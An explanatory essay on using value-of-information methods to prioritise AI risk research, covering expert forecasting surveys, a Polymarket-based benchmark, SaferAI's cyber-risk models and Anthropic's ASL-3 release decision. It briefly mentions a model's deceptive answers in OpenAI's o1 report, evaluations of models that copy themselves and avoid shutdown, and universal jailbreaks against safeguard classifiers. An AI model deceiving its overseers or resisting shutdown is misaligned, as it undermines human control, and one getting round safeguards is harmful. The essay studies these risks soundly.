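Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 3% and sees a 15% chance of an event that would raise this estimate to 10%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 3%, so the estimate must fall to about 1.8% if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at 0.194 bits. It would rise to 0.469 if the event happened, because 10% is a less certain forecast than 3%, and fall to 0.128 if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.179, so learning whether the event happens would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty by about 0.015 bits on average, or 8% of the starting amount.

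Only an oracle who knew whether AI would cause extinction could remove the whole 0.194 bits. Researchers usually report the percentage of uncertainty removed because forecasters start with such different probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has only 0.011 bits to remove, so even a very informative answer would look small when measured in bits.

A question about a dramatic event has zero VOI if the answer wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run two large projects of this kind, describes a forecaster who also starts at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. This forecaster's estimate of AI risk would stay at 3% whether or not such an attack happened.

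### Asking experts what they would need to see

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk between May 2022 and October 2023. They also interviewed three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Most interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions.

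Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. In all, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated smaller selections. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

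The table shows how much of each group's uncertainty the answers would remove on average. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
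| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
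| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment for superintelligence (the best of the popular questions) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but this was not statistically significant (p = .10). The average interview question due by 2030 would remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty.

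The comparison also gives the interview questions an advantage. Users of forecasting websites mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake, such as whether an AI will be able to make a full-length film. The interview questions came from people trying to be informative, and most reached the shortlist because raters had scored them highly. The researchers drew two more questions at random from the bottom half of the list. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular questions, so unfiltered interview questions might not have done so well.

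With only eight raters, individual answers matter a great deal. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Learning the answer to this question would therefore be expected to reduce this person's uncertainty about extinction by 25%, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven raters. Without that answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would still be around six times as informative as the popular ones.

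The superforecasters' unstable answers are a more serious problem. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their one-minute and 20-minute scores was 0.03. Everyone who gave a quick answer about deep learning revenue implied that the question was worthless, but two months later it ranked second. Ratings of the later questions were much steadier, but only the 2030 comparison with the popular questions is statistically significant.

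McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the rankings, because there is little evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead or that people can reliably say how they would update their forecasts. Some forecasters initially gave impossible answers, in which the event followed by extinction was more likely than extinction overall.

These ratings date from 2023, and at least one of the questions now looks settled. The question was whether any of three things would happen by 2030, one of which was a top AI company reporting deceptive behavior by its own state-of-the-art model. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, published in December 2024, described a small fraction of the model's answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had put the chance of a yes at 32% and expected a yes to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 3.2 on average. The experts had put the chance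 at 66% and expected a yes to barely change their estimates.

The expert who suggested this question originally described a more serious event, in which a deployed system does something bad and an inquiry finds that it was not a mistake. A few deceptive answers in a company's tests are weaker evidence, so a yes resolution may not change the superforecasters' views as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues proposed surveying them again once the questions resolve, which this question could make possible before 2030.

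Another question may also resolve early. It would resolve yes if, among other ways, AI products that make complex purchases on their own reached a million users by 2030, and AI companies already offer agents that can shop online. But the superforecasters rated this question the least informative of all the interview questions, so a yes should hardly change their minds about AI risk.

The most informative questions for the experts were also the ones that resolve furthest in the future. Questions that resolve by 2030 would remove 0.63% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for those that resolve later. A funder who hopes to change these experts' minds this decade therefore has few informative questions to choose from.

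### One test that would move both camps

Arguing doesn't seem to change many minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a follow-up project that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned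 participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the political response to AI that spring, not the skeptics' arguments.

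Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The researchers then calculated how much each answer could be expected to change each person's view and to narrow the gap between pairs of opponents. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

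This evaluation could change minds in both camps because each would respond to a different result. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a real demonstration seriously, so a positive finding would raise their estimates. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these capabilities appearing. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

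That is a small change for one of the best questions they found. Much of the disagreement is about timing, which a result in 2030 is unlikely to settle. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

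Near-term forecasts can also be wrong. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. If people misjudge how likely an event is, they will also misjudge how much they can expect to learn from asking about it.

The evaluation question may also be poorly worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project objected that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. If the criteria are too strict, a negative result is weak evidence that models are safe, and the concerned group would have less reason to lower its estimate of the risk.

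### Using market prices instead of stated beliefs

Both projects rely on people predicting how they would react to news. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a contract reflects traders' combined estimate of how likely an event is. The researchers gave eight AI models 293 questions from Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed an event to watch for within the next month. A separate AI model then looked up whether and when that event had happened, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the event with the average in the 24 hours after.

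A market shows how traders reacted to what happened, but not how they would have reacted otherwise. Dai and colleagues therefore scored each price change with a formula known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the price before and p′ the price after:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

For the invented forecaster, this gives 0.076 bits if the event happens and 0.004 if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by the 15% and 85% chances of those outcomes, is the same 0.015 bits as before. The average score over many questions therefore estimates belief-based VOI, although a single question's score doesn't.

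| How the event was chosen | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| The other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| A random moment | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. Random timing still scores 0.007, nearly half the best model's score, because prices move all the time. The hindsight figure is an upper limit, and no model could be expected to reach it because some of the largest price changes came from surprises.

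The models tested were not the newest. The test uses events from September 2025 onwards, and a model trained later might already know the outcomes. The eight models' scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90), so newer models may well do better, but testing them fairly would require questions that are still unresolved.

The exact wording made a large difference here too. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models generated versions of a question on whether the police would arrest a suspect. When the police arrested two suspects, the market price rose from about 24% to 43%, and the question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, so this question scored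 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the answers improved forecasts. They told three other AI models how each proposed event had turned out and asked them to forecast the original question. The forecasters' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when they had the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions.

Market prices are an imperfect record of what traders learned from an event, because other news may move prices on the same day. Also, 64% of the proposed events didn't happen before their deadline, so traders had no clear moment to react to. Researchers can't use markets this way for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. CruxBench can show who is good at writing informative questions about the next few months, but that skill may not extend to risks decades away.

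### When a change of mind is worth nothing

Suppose the same policy is best whether the risk of extinction is 1%, 20% or anything in between. The invented forecaster will end up at 1.8% or 10%, so the answer won't change the policy. It removes 8% of the uncertainty but has a decision value of zero. One skeptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues thought the same was true of the whole dispute, because policymakers should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. If the skeptic is right, a study that got the two camps to agree would be of no use to policymakers.

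Belief-based VOI can also rank questions in the wrong order. To compare it with decision value, suppose the 3% is the chance that a new model is dangerous. In the release example, the developer should add safeguards when that chance is above 4%. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards lost 293 units instead of 960, the threshold would be 12%, and if it lost 120 units, the threshold would be 25%. The table compares two events that could change the developer's estimate.

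| | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 15% | 2% |
| Chance of danger if it does | 10% | 20% |
| Uncertainty removed | 8% | 3.5% |
| Decision value if the threshold is 4% | 9 | 3.2 |
| Decision value if the threshold is 12% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decision value if the threshold is 25% | 0 | 0 |

The first event always removes more uncertainty, but at a threshold of 12% only the second could change what the developer does, and at 25% neither could.

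The case for belief-based VOI is stronger when the decisions are many or unknown. Governments, companies and charities may all use the same forecast, and each may act at a different level of risk. Suppose each has a threshold t, so that a needless precaution costs it t and a missing one costs it 1 − t. With a probability of p, the best it can do is an expected loss of (1 − p)t or p(1 − t), whichever is smaller. If thresholds of every size exist and each counts in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), the losses add up to the entropy:

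∫₀¹ min{(1 − p)t, p(1 − t)} / (t(1 − t)) dt = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula with natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The expected fall in entropy is therefore an answer's total decision value for this mix of decision-makers. A 1% threshold gets about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold, which seems reasonable for extinction, since many people would want precautions even if the risk were low.

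The same formula shows when not to rely on entropy. All of the 0.015 bits in the first example come from decision-makers whose thresholds lie between 1.8% and 10%, because nobody else would change their decision. A funder who knows that the important decisions have thresholds outside this range should ignore the 8%, but one who has no idea where the thresholds lie can reasonably use it to draw up a shortlist.

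All of this assumes that a single probability is a good summary of what someone believes. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three hidden faces. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and looking at the hidden faces would narrow that range. A single figure in the middle of the range would not show how much there was to find out.

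A question can also score highly even if nobody can research it. The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people without an adequate response. They can learn that the answer is yes only after the deaths, too late for many of the decisions it might have informed. Another highly informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. An inexpensive survey could answer that, but it would only pass on what those peers had learned elsewhere.

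A government or company can pay to test models for dangerous capabilities now, instead of waiting until 2030. To work out how much to spend, it would still have to decide what it would do after each result.

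## Which numbers in a model of AI cyber risk are worth pinning down

A developer who tests an AI model for hacking skills learns what it can do, but not how much damage criminals would do with it. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and several other organizations published a way to estimate that damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

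### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Each risk model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack. It multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete several steps, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded.

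Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups each make 20 attempts a year at an attack with four steps. The chances of completing the steps are 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%, so 5% of attempts succeed. If each success does $1 million of damage, the harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the chance for the third step to 64%, so that 8% of attempts succeed. It also attracts two more groups, lets every group make 30 attempts a year, and raises the damage per success to $1.2 million. The harm is then about $35 million a year, more than three times as much, even though none of the four factors (groups, attempts per group, success rate and damage per success) has doubled.

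The researchers linked these factors to two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, experts looked at five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what the factor would be if each task were the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Like the crane experts, they answered alone, discussed the results and then revised. A computer then drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, repeating this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

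Nine experts did this for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

### What the risk models found

With AI as capable as the best of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. With AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, expected harm was significantly higher still. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second set of results is probably a better guide to the present.

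Expected harm fell at first in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation in the simulated experts' answers was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI, and left out some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average. The fall may therefore be partly due to how the AI model estimates ranges.

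Human experts and experts simulated by an AI model both estimated the ransomware scenario for small businesses. Their estimates of probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large. In the human experts' results, the average lay above the middle half of the simulated totals, so a few extreme possibilities accounted for much of the expected harm.

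Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think comparisons between scenarios can help set priorities. They assume that defenders do not adapt and that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

### Why the widest uncertainty may not be the one to study

Murray and colleagues argue that funding for risk assessment should go to experiments that "maximize the value of information", meaning those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. This is belief-based VOI. They suggest finding candidates by looking for the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of harm, or for the disagreement between experts that most affects the result.

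Both are reasonable if the aim is a better estimate. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* shows that when estimating a quantity with a squared-error penalty, the value of learning an input is the expected reduction in the estimate's variance. But both can lead a developer who has to decide about safeguards to choose the wrong study.

Suppose attackers could use an AI model in two ways, route A and route B. The developer can buy a separate safeguard against each route, and each safeguard prevents all the harm from its route. The numbers in this example are invented.

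| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm, with even odds | 40 or 120 | 5 or 25 |
| Expected harm | 80 | 15 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 30 | 10 |
| Best choice today | Buy | Buy |
| Best choice if the harm is known to be low | Buy | Don't buy |
| Value of learning the harm | 0 | 2.5 |

The safeguard against route A is worth buying even if the harm is only 40, so learning the size of the harm is worth nothing. For route B, there is a 50% chance of learning that the harm is 5, in which case the developer saves 5 by accepting the harm instead of paying 10 for the safeguard. The information is therefore worth 2.5.

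Both of the suggested methods would have the researchers study route A, which contributes 120 of the upper estimate of 145. If one expert expects the low figures and another the high ones, they disagree by 80 about route A and by only 20 about route B. But both would buy the safeguard against route A, while only one would buy the safeguard against route B. A question can also be worth studying when experts agree on the odds. If both think the odds for route B are even, learning the answer is still worth 2.5.

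The width of an uncertainty does limit how much an answer can be worth. With an all-or-nothing safeguard like these, learning the size of the harm is worth at most half its standard deviation, which is 20 for route A and 5 for route B. In this example, the value reaches that limit when the safeguard costs as much as the expected harm. A researcher can therefore rule out a question because its uncertainty is narrow, but needs to know the safeguard's cost before choosing a question for its wide uncertainty. If the safeguard against route A cost 70 instead of 30, the answer would be worth 15, and route A would be the one to study.

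The SaferAI team already rules out some questions this way. It did not ask experts how AI would change steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because making such a step certain to succeed would raise the total by at most 18%. This saves the experts' time, though 18% could matter if the decision were close.

For the cyber scenarios, the team measured how much knowing each of the four factors would shift the distribution of total harm. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so this measure gives a funder little reason to study one before another. Knowing one factor could still be much more useful for a decision than knowing another, as it was for the engineer choosing between three protection systems.

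### What the risk models would need

To calculate decision values, the researchers would have to add three things:

- **Options.** The developer might release the AI model as it is, add safeguards, limit who can use it, or wait. The analyst has to estimate how much each option would change each of the four factors.
- **Costs.** These include delay and lost benefits as well as spending. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that companies must also weigh how much their models help defenders, since many cyber skills are useful to both sides.
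- **A price on harm.** The risk models count economic losses in dollars. Attacks on hospitals or power grids can also kill people, and a developer has to decide how heavily to weigh losses that fall on others.

The most important number missing from the risk models is the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI model's abilities. Murray and colleagues left it out because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, but they suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by this chance. Safeguards are meant to lower it, so without it the risk models cannot be used to compare a standard release with a safer one.

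With these additions, an analyst could estimate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for each parameter from the existing simulation runs, using the regression shortcut developed for medical trials. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) calls this kind of measure the most powerful form of sensitivity analysis, because it ranks variables by their effect on what people should do and expresses that effect in units of value.

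### What the numbers cost

One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert, and few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each of the nine had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone.

Other risks would be harder to model than cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident records, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Even the cyber records are incomplete, because attackers do not publicize their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks.

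The team tested whether its expert reviewers would notice bad numbers by giving one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and deliberate errors. The link from benchmarks to harm is probably weaker. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum discussion of the risk models, includes the comment that relying on two benchmarks is "probably the main limitation".

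*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, drawn up after a workshop with 22 experts. One problem is that most risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. Their product averages 4 if they are independent and 5 if they always have the same value, so assuming independence understates the harm. Estimating the correlations is laborious because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

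The risk models also leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. They cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest reading many of the totals as lower bounds. A lower bound can justify a safeguard if it is above the safeguard's cost, but otherwise the developer still doesn't know whether to buy it.

Nobody can yet check the totals against outcomes, because the catastrophes that matter most have not happened. Researchers could check parts of a risk model against uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Estimates from simulated experts are a further worry, because they come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers have not settled how to combine test results, incident reports and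 trials in a single risk model, or how to present the uncertainty so that decision-makers can use it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it may matter more for risk models to agree on which measures work best than to get the total right. That is true for dividing a fixed budget, but not for deciding whether to spend at all. If one risk model used the low figures for both routes and another used the high ones, the safeguard against route A would rank first in both, but the safeguard against route B would be worth buying in only one of them.

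### Whether one probability can express ignorance

A deeper objection is that a single probability hides ignorance, as it does for the die with hidden faces. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET paper that uses that example, proposes splitting each judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). From these come three separate figures:

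- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both give a probability of 25% even if one has nothing left to learn and the other almost everything. For the first, C is 0.25, N is 0.75 and I is zero, so belief and plausibility are both 25%. For the second, C is 0.001, N is 0.003 and I is 0.996, so belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

A Bayesian can reply that this is a reason to keep more than the average. Suppose each of the die's three hidden faces has a one-in-three chance of bearing a star. The chance of rolling a star is then 1/3, the same as for an ordinary die with two stars and nothing hidden. If a ticket that pays a dollar for a star costs 40 cents, it is a bad buy for either die. But looking at the hidden faces before deciding whether to buy is worth 3.2 cents, because they might show enough stars to make the ticket a good buy, while looking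 at the ordinary die is worth nothing. A VOI calculation therefore does separate ignorance from chance, provided the analyst keeps the whole spread of possibilities, as the SaferAI team does with its experts' ranges.

The reply does not explain where the one-in-three chance came from. Lohn notes that a Bayesian in effect treats ignorance as a uniform prior. If each hidden face has an even chance of bearing a star, the chance of rolling a star rises to 42%, the ticket is worth buying, and looking is worth 5.4 cents. The visible faces do not show which assumption is right, and Lohn argues that probability distributions often impose a structure nobody can justify.

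Interval methods let people avoid that choice. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% estimate gives a range of 25% to 50% instead. But intervals are harder to calculate with, which is one reason Murray and colleagues used ordinary probabilities.

Another problem with belief and plausibility is that different rules for combining experts' views can give different results. Suppose two independent experts assign probabilities of 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. A policymaker who would act at 10% gets no clear answer, and Lohn acknowledges this is an important shortcoming.

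Lohn also thinks ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, because they are common enough to provide statistics. The objection is therefore weaker for these risk models than for forecasts of human extinction, though it is somewhat stronger when experts estimate the effects of AI more capable than any they have seen.

Intervals can still show which questions to drop. The harm from route A lies between 40 and 120, always above the safeguard's cost of 30, so the developer should buy the safeguard whatever the odds. The harm from route B lies between 5 and 25, which could be below or above its safeguard's cost of 10, so the right choice depends on the odds. Learning the true harm from route B is worth nothing if the developer is already sure of either figure, and worth at most 3.75, when the high figure has a 25% chance. The developer's advisers can therefore agree not to study route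 A, and to pay no more than 3.75 to study route B, even if they disagree about the probabilities.

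## Anthropic's choice to add safeguards without a settled answer

Developers often have to choose safeguards before they know how dangerous a model is. In May 2025, Anthropic was ready to release its Claude Opus 4 model but had not established whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It released the model with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had needed and continued testing.

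Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, used test results and capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needed. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the baseline. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, ASL-3 applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, so an inconclusive result led to the same action as a positive one.

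### What the tests could not rule out

In its system card, a safety report released with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguished rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it is above. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they typically involve trials with people.

On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted towards ruling out ASL-3, and a score above 80% would have counted towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some of the steps towards a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In an uplift trial, Opus 4 improved people's weapons plans 2.53-fold, which was below the 2.8-fold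 limit Anthropic considered acceptable but too close to it for the company to rule out the danger.

Anthropic used judgment in applying these cut-offs. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, also scored above the rule-out line on the first virology task, at 55%. Anthropic judged from the evidence as a whole that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, and released it under ASL-2.

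The tests mattered for Sonnet 4, since it would otherwise have needed the stricter safeguards too. Their effect on Opus 4 is harder to judge. The system card gives the inconclusive results as the reason for the precaution. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to put stricter safeguards on its next frontier model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them, and to start learning how to improve them. If that decision was firm, the only result that could have changed the launch was one showing a need for the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic ruled out that need.

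### What the safeguards covered and cost

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, because making a weapon takes long, repeated help. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up.

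The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Two people had to approve access to them, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not the most capable state hackers.

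Anthropic did not give a total cost for the safeguards. It expected the classifiers to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, though many of them would presumably have been employed there without the safeguards. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the costs to its operations as reasonable.

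The company also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Releasing the model without safeguards it did need would have been harder to undo, because nobody can recall stolen weights or a weapon someone has already built.

### OpenAI's decision two months later

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but treated it as High anyway. The safeguards included always-on classifiers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and training to refuse risky requests.

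The test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology benchmark, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model, but did about as well as o3 on some others. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised OpenAI's decision as a good precaution. OpenAI then took the same precaution with GPT-5 and explained it in almost the same words.

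### Cheap safeguards make tests less valuable

Neither company published a VOI calculation, so what follows is an outside analysis. It uses the invented numbers from the release example, where the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and precaution is the default.

Learning the truth then helps only by sparing a safe model unnecessary safeguards, so

EVPI = chance that the model is safe × cost of the precaution

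This again gives 0.9 × 40 = 36. If the safeguards cost only 5 units, the result falls to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although the developer is just as unsure about the model. The table varies the cost and keeps everything else the same. The last column is for the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones.

| Cost of unnecessary safeguards | Best choice without a test | EVPI | Value of the 80% test |
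|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Add safeguards | 4.5 | 0 |
| 40 | Add safeguards | 36 | 13.2 |
| 100 | Add safeguards | 90 | 61.8 |
| 200 | Standard release | 96 | 58.8 |

The test is worthless in the first row because cheap safeguards also require stronger evidence to remove. The chance of danger has to be below about 0.5% instead of 4%, and it only falls to 2.4% when the test finds no danger. The test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models to be worth anything.

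In the last row, the safeguards cost too much to justify adding them for a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. In this case, information helps when the model turns out to be dangerous, so EVPI is that chance times the harm the safeguards would prevent, 0.1 × 960 = 96.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, Anthropic had little reason to delay Opus 4 for a better answer about whether the model needed them. Rule-in evaluations were even less useful for this decision, since a positive result would only have confirmed a choice already made. A firm answer might still have been useful to others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its uncertainty made its case weak.

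### Which tests keep their value

A developer who has added safeguards still needs to know whether they work. Suppose the safeguards cost 5 units and have a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes them useless against a dangerous model. The developer can fix the flaw for 3 units, but only after finding it. A test that is certain to find the flaw is worth 0.2 × (0.1 × 960 − 3) = 18.6 units, about four times as much as learning for certain whether the model is dangerous.

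Anthropic bought this kind of information through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. The bounty and other attempts to break the classifiers turned up a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to fix the weaknesses.

Research can also make a precaution less burdensome. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. This time the precaution was burdensome. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while the company developed more precise classifiers. In August, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that cut these diversions by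 about 85% in its tests.

If the cost of the safeguards in the release example fell by 85%, from 40 to 6, and they worked as well as before, the developer would gain 0.9 × 34 = 30.6. That is most of the 36 that perfect information would be worth, and the developer could get it without finding out whether the model was dangerous.

Tests are also still valuable at the next threshold, where safeguards cost more. Some of the security Anthropic once planned for its higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cannot add such safeguards to every model, so it needs to know which models require them. In 2025, it therefore focused on ruling out the need for ASL-4 for both Claude 4 models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

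### How Anthropic decides now

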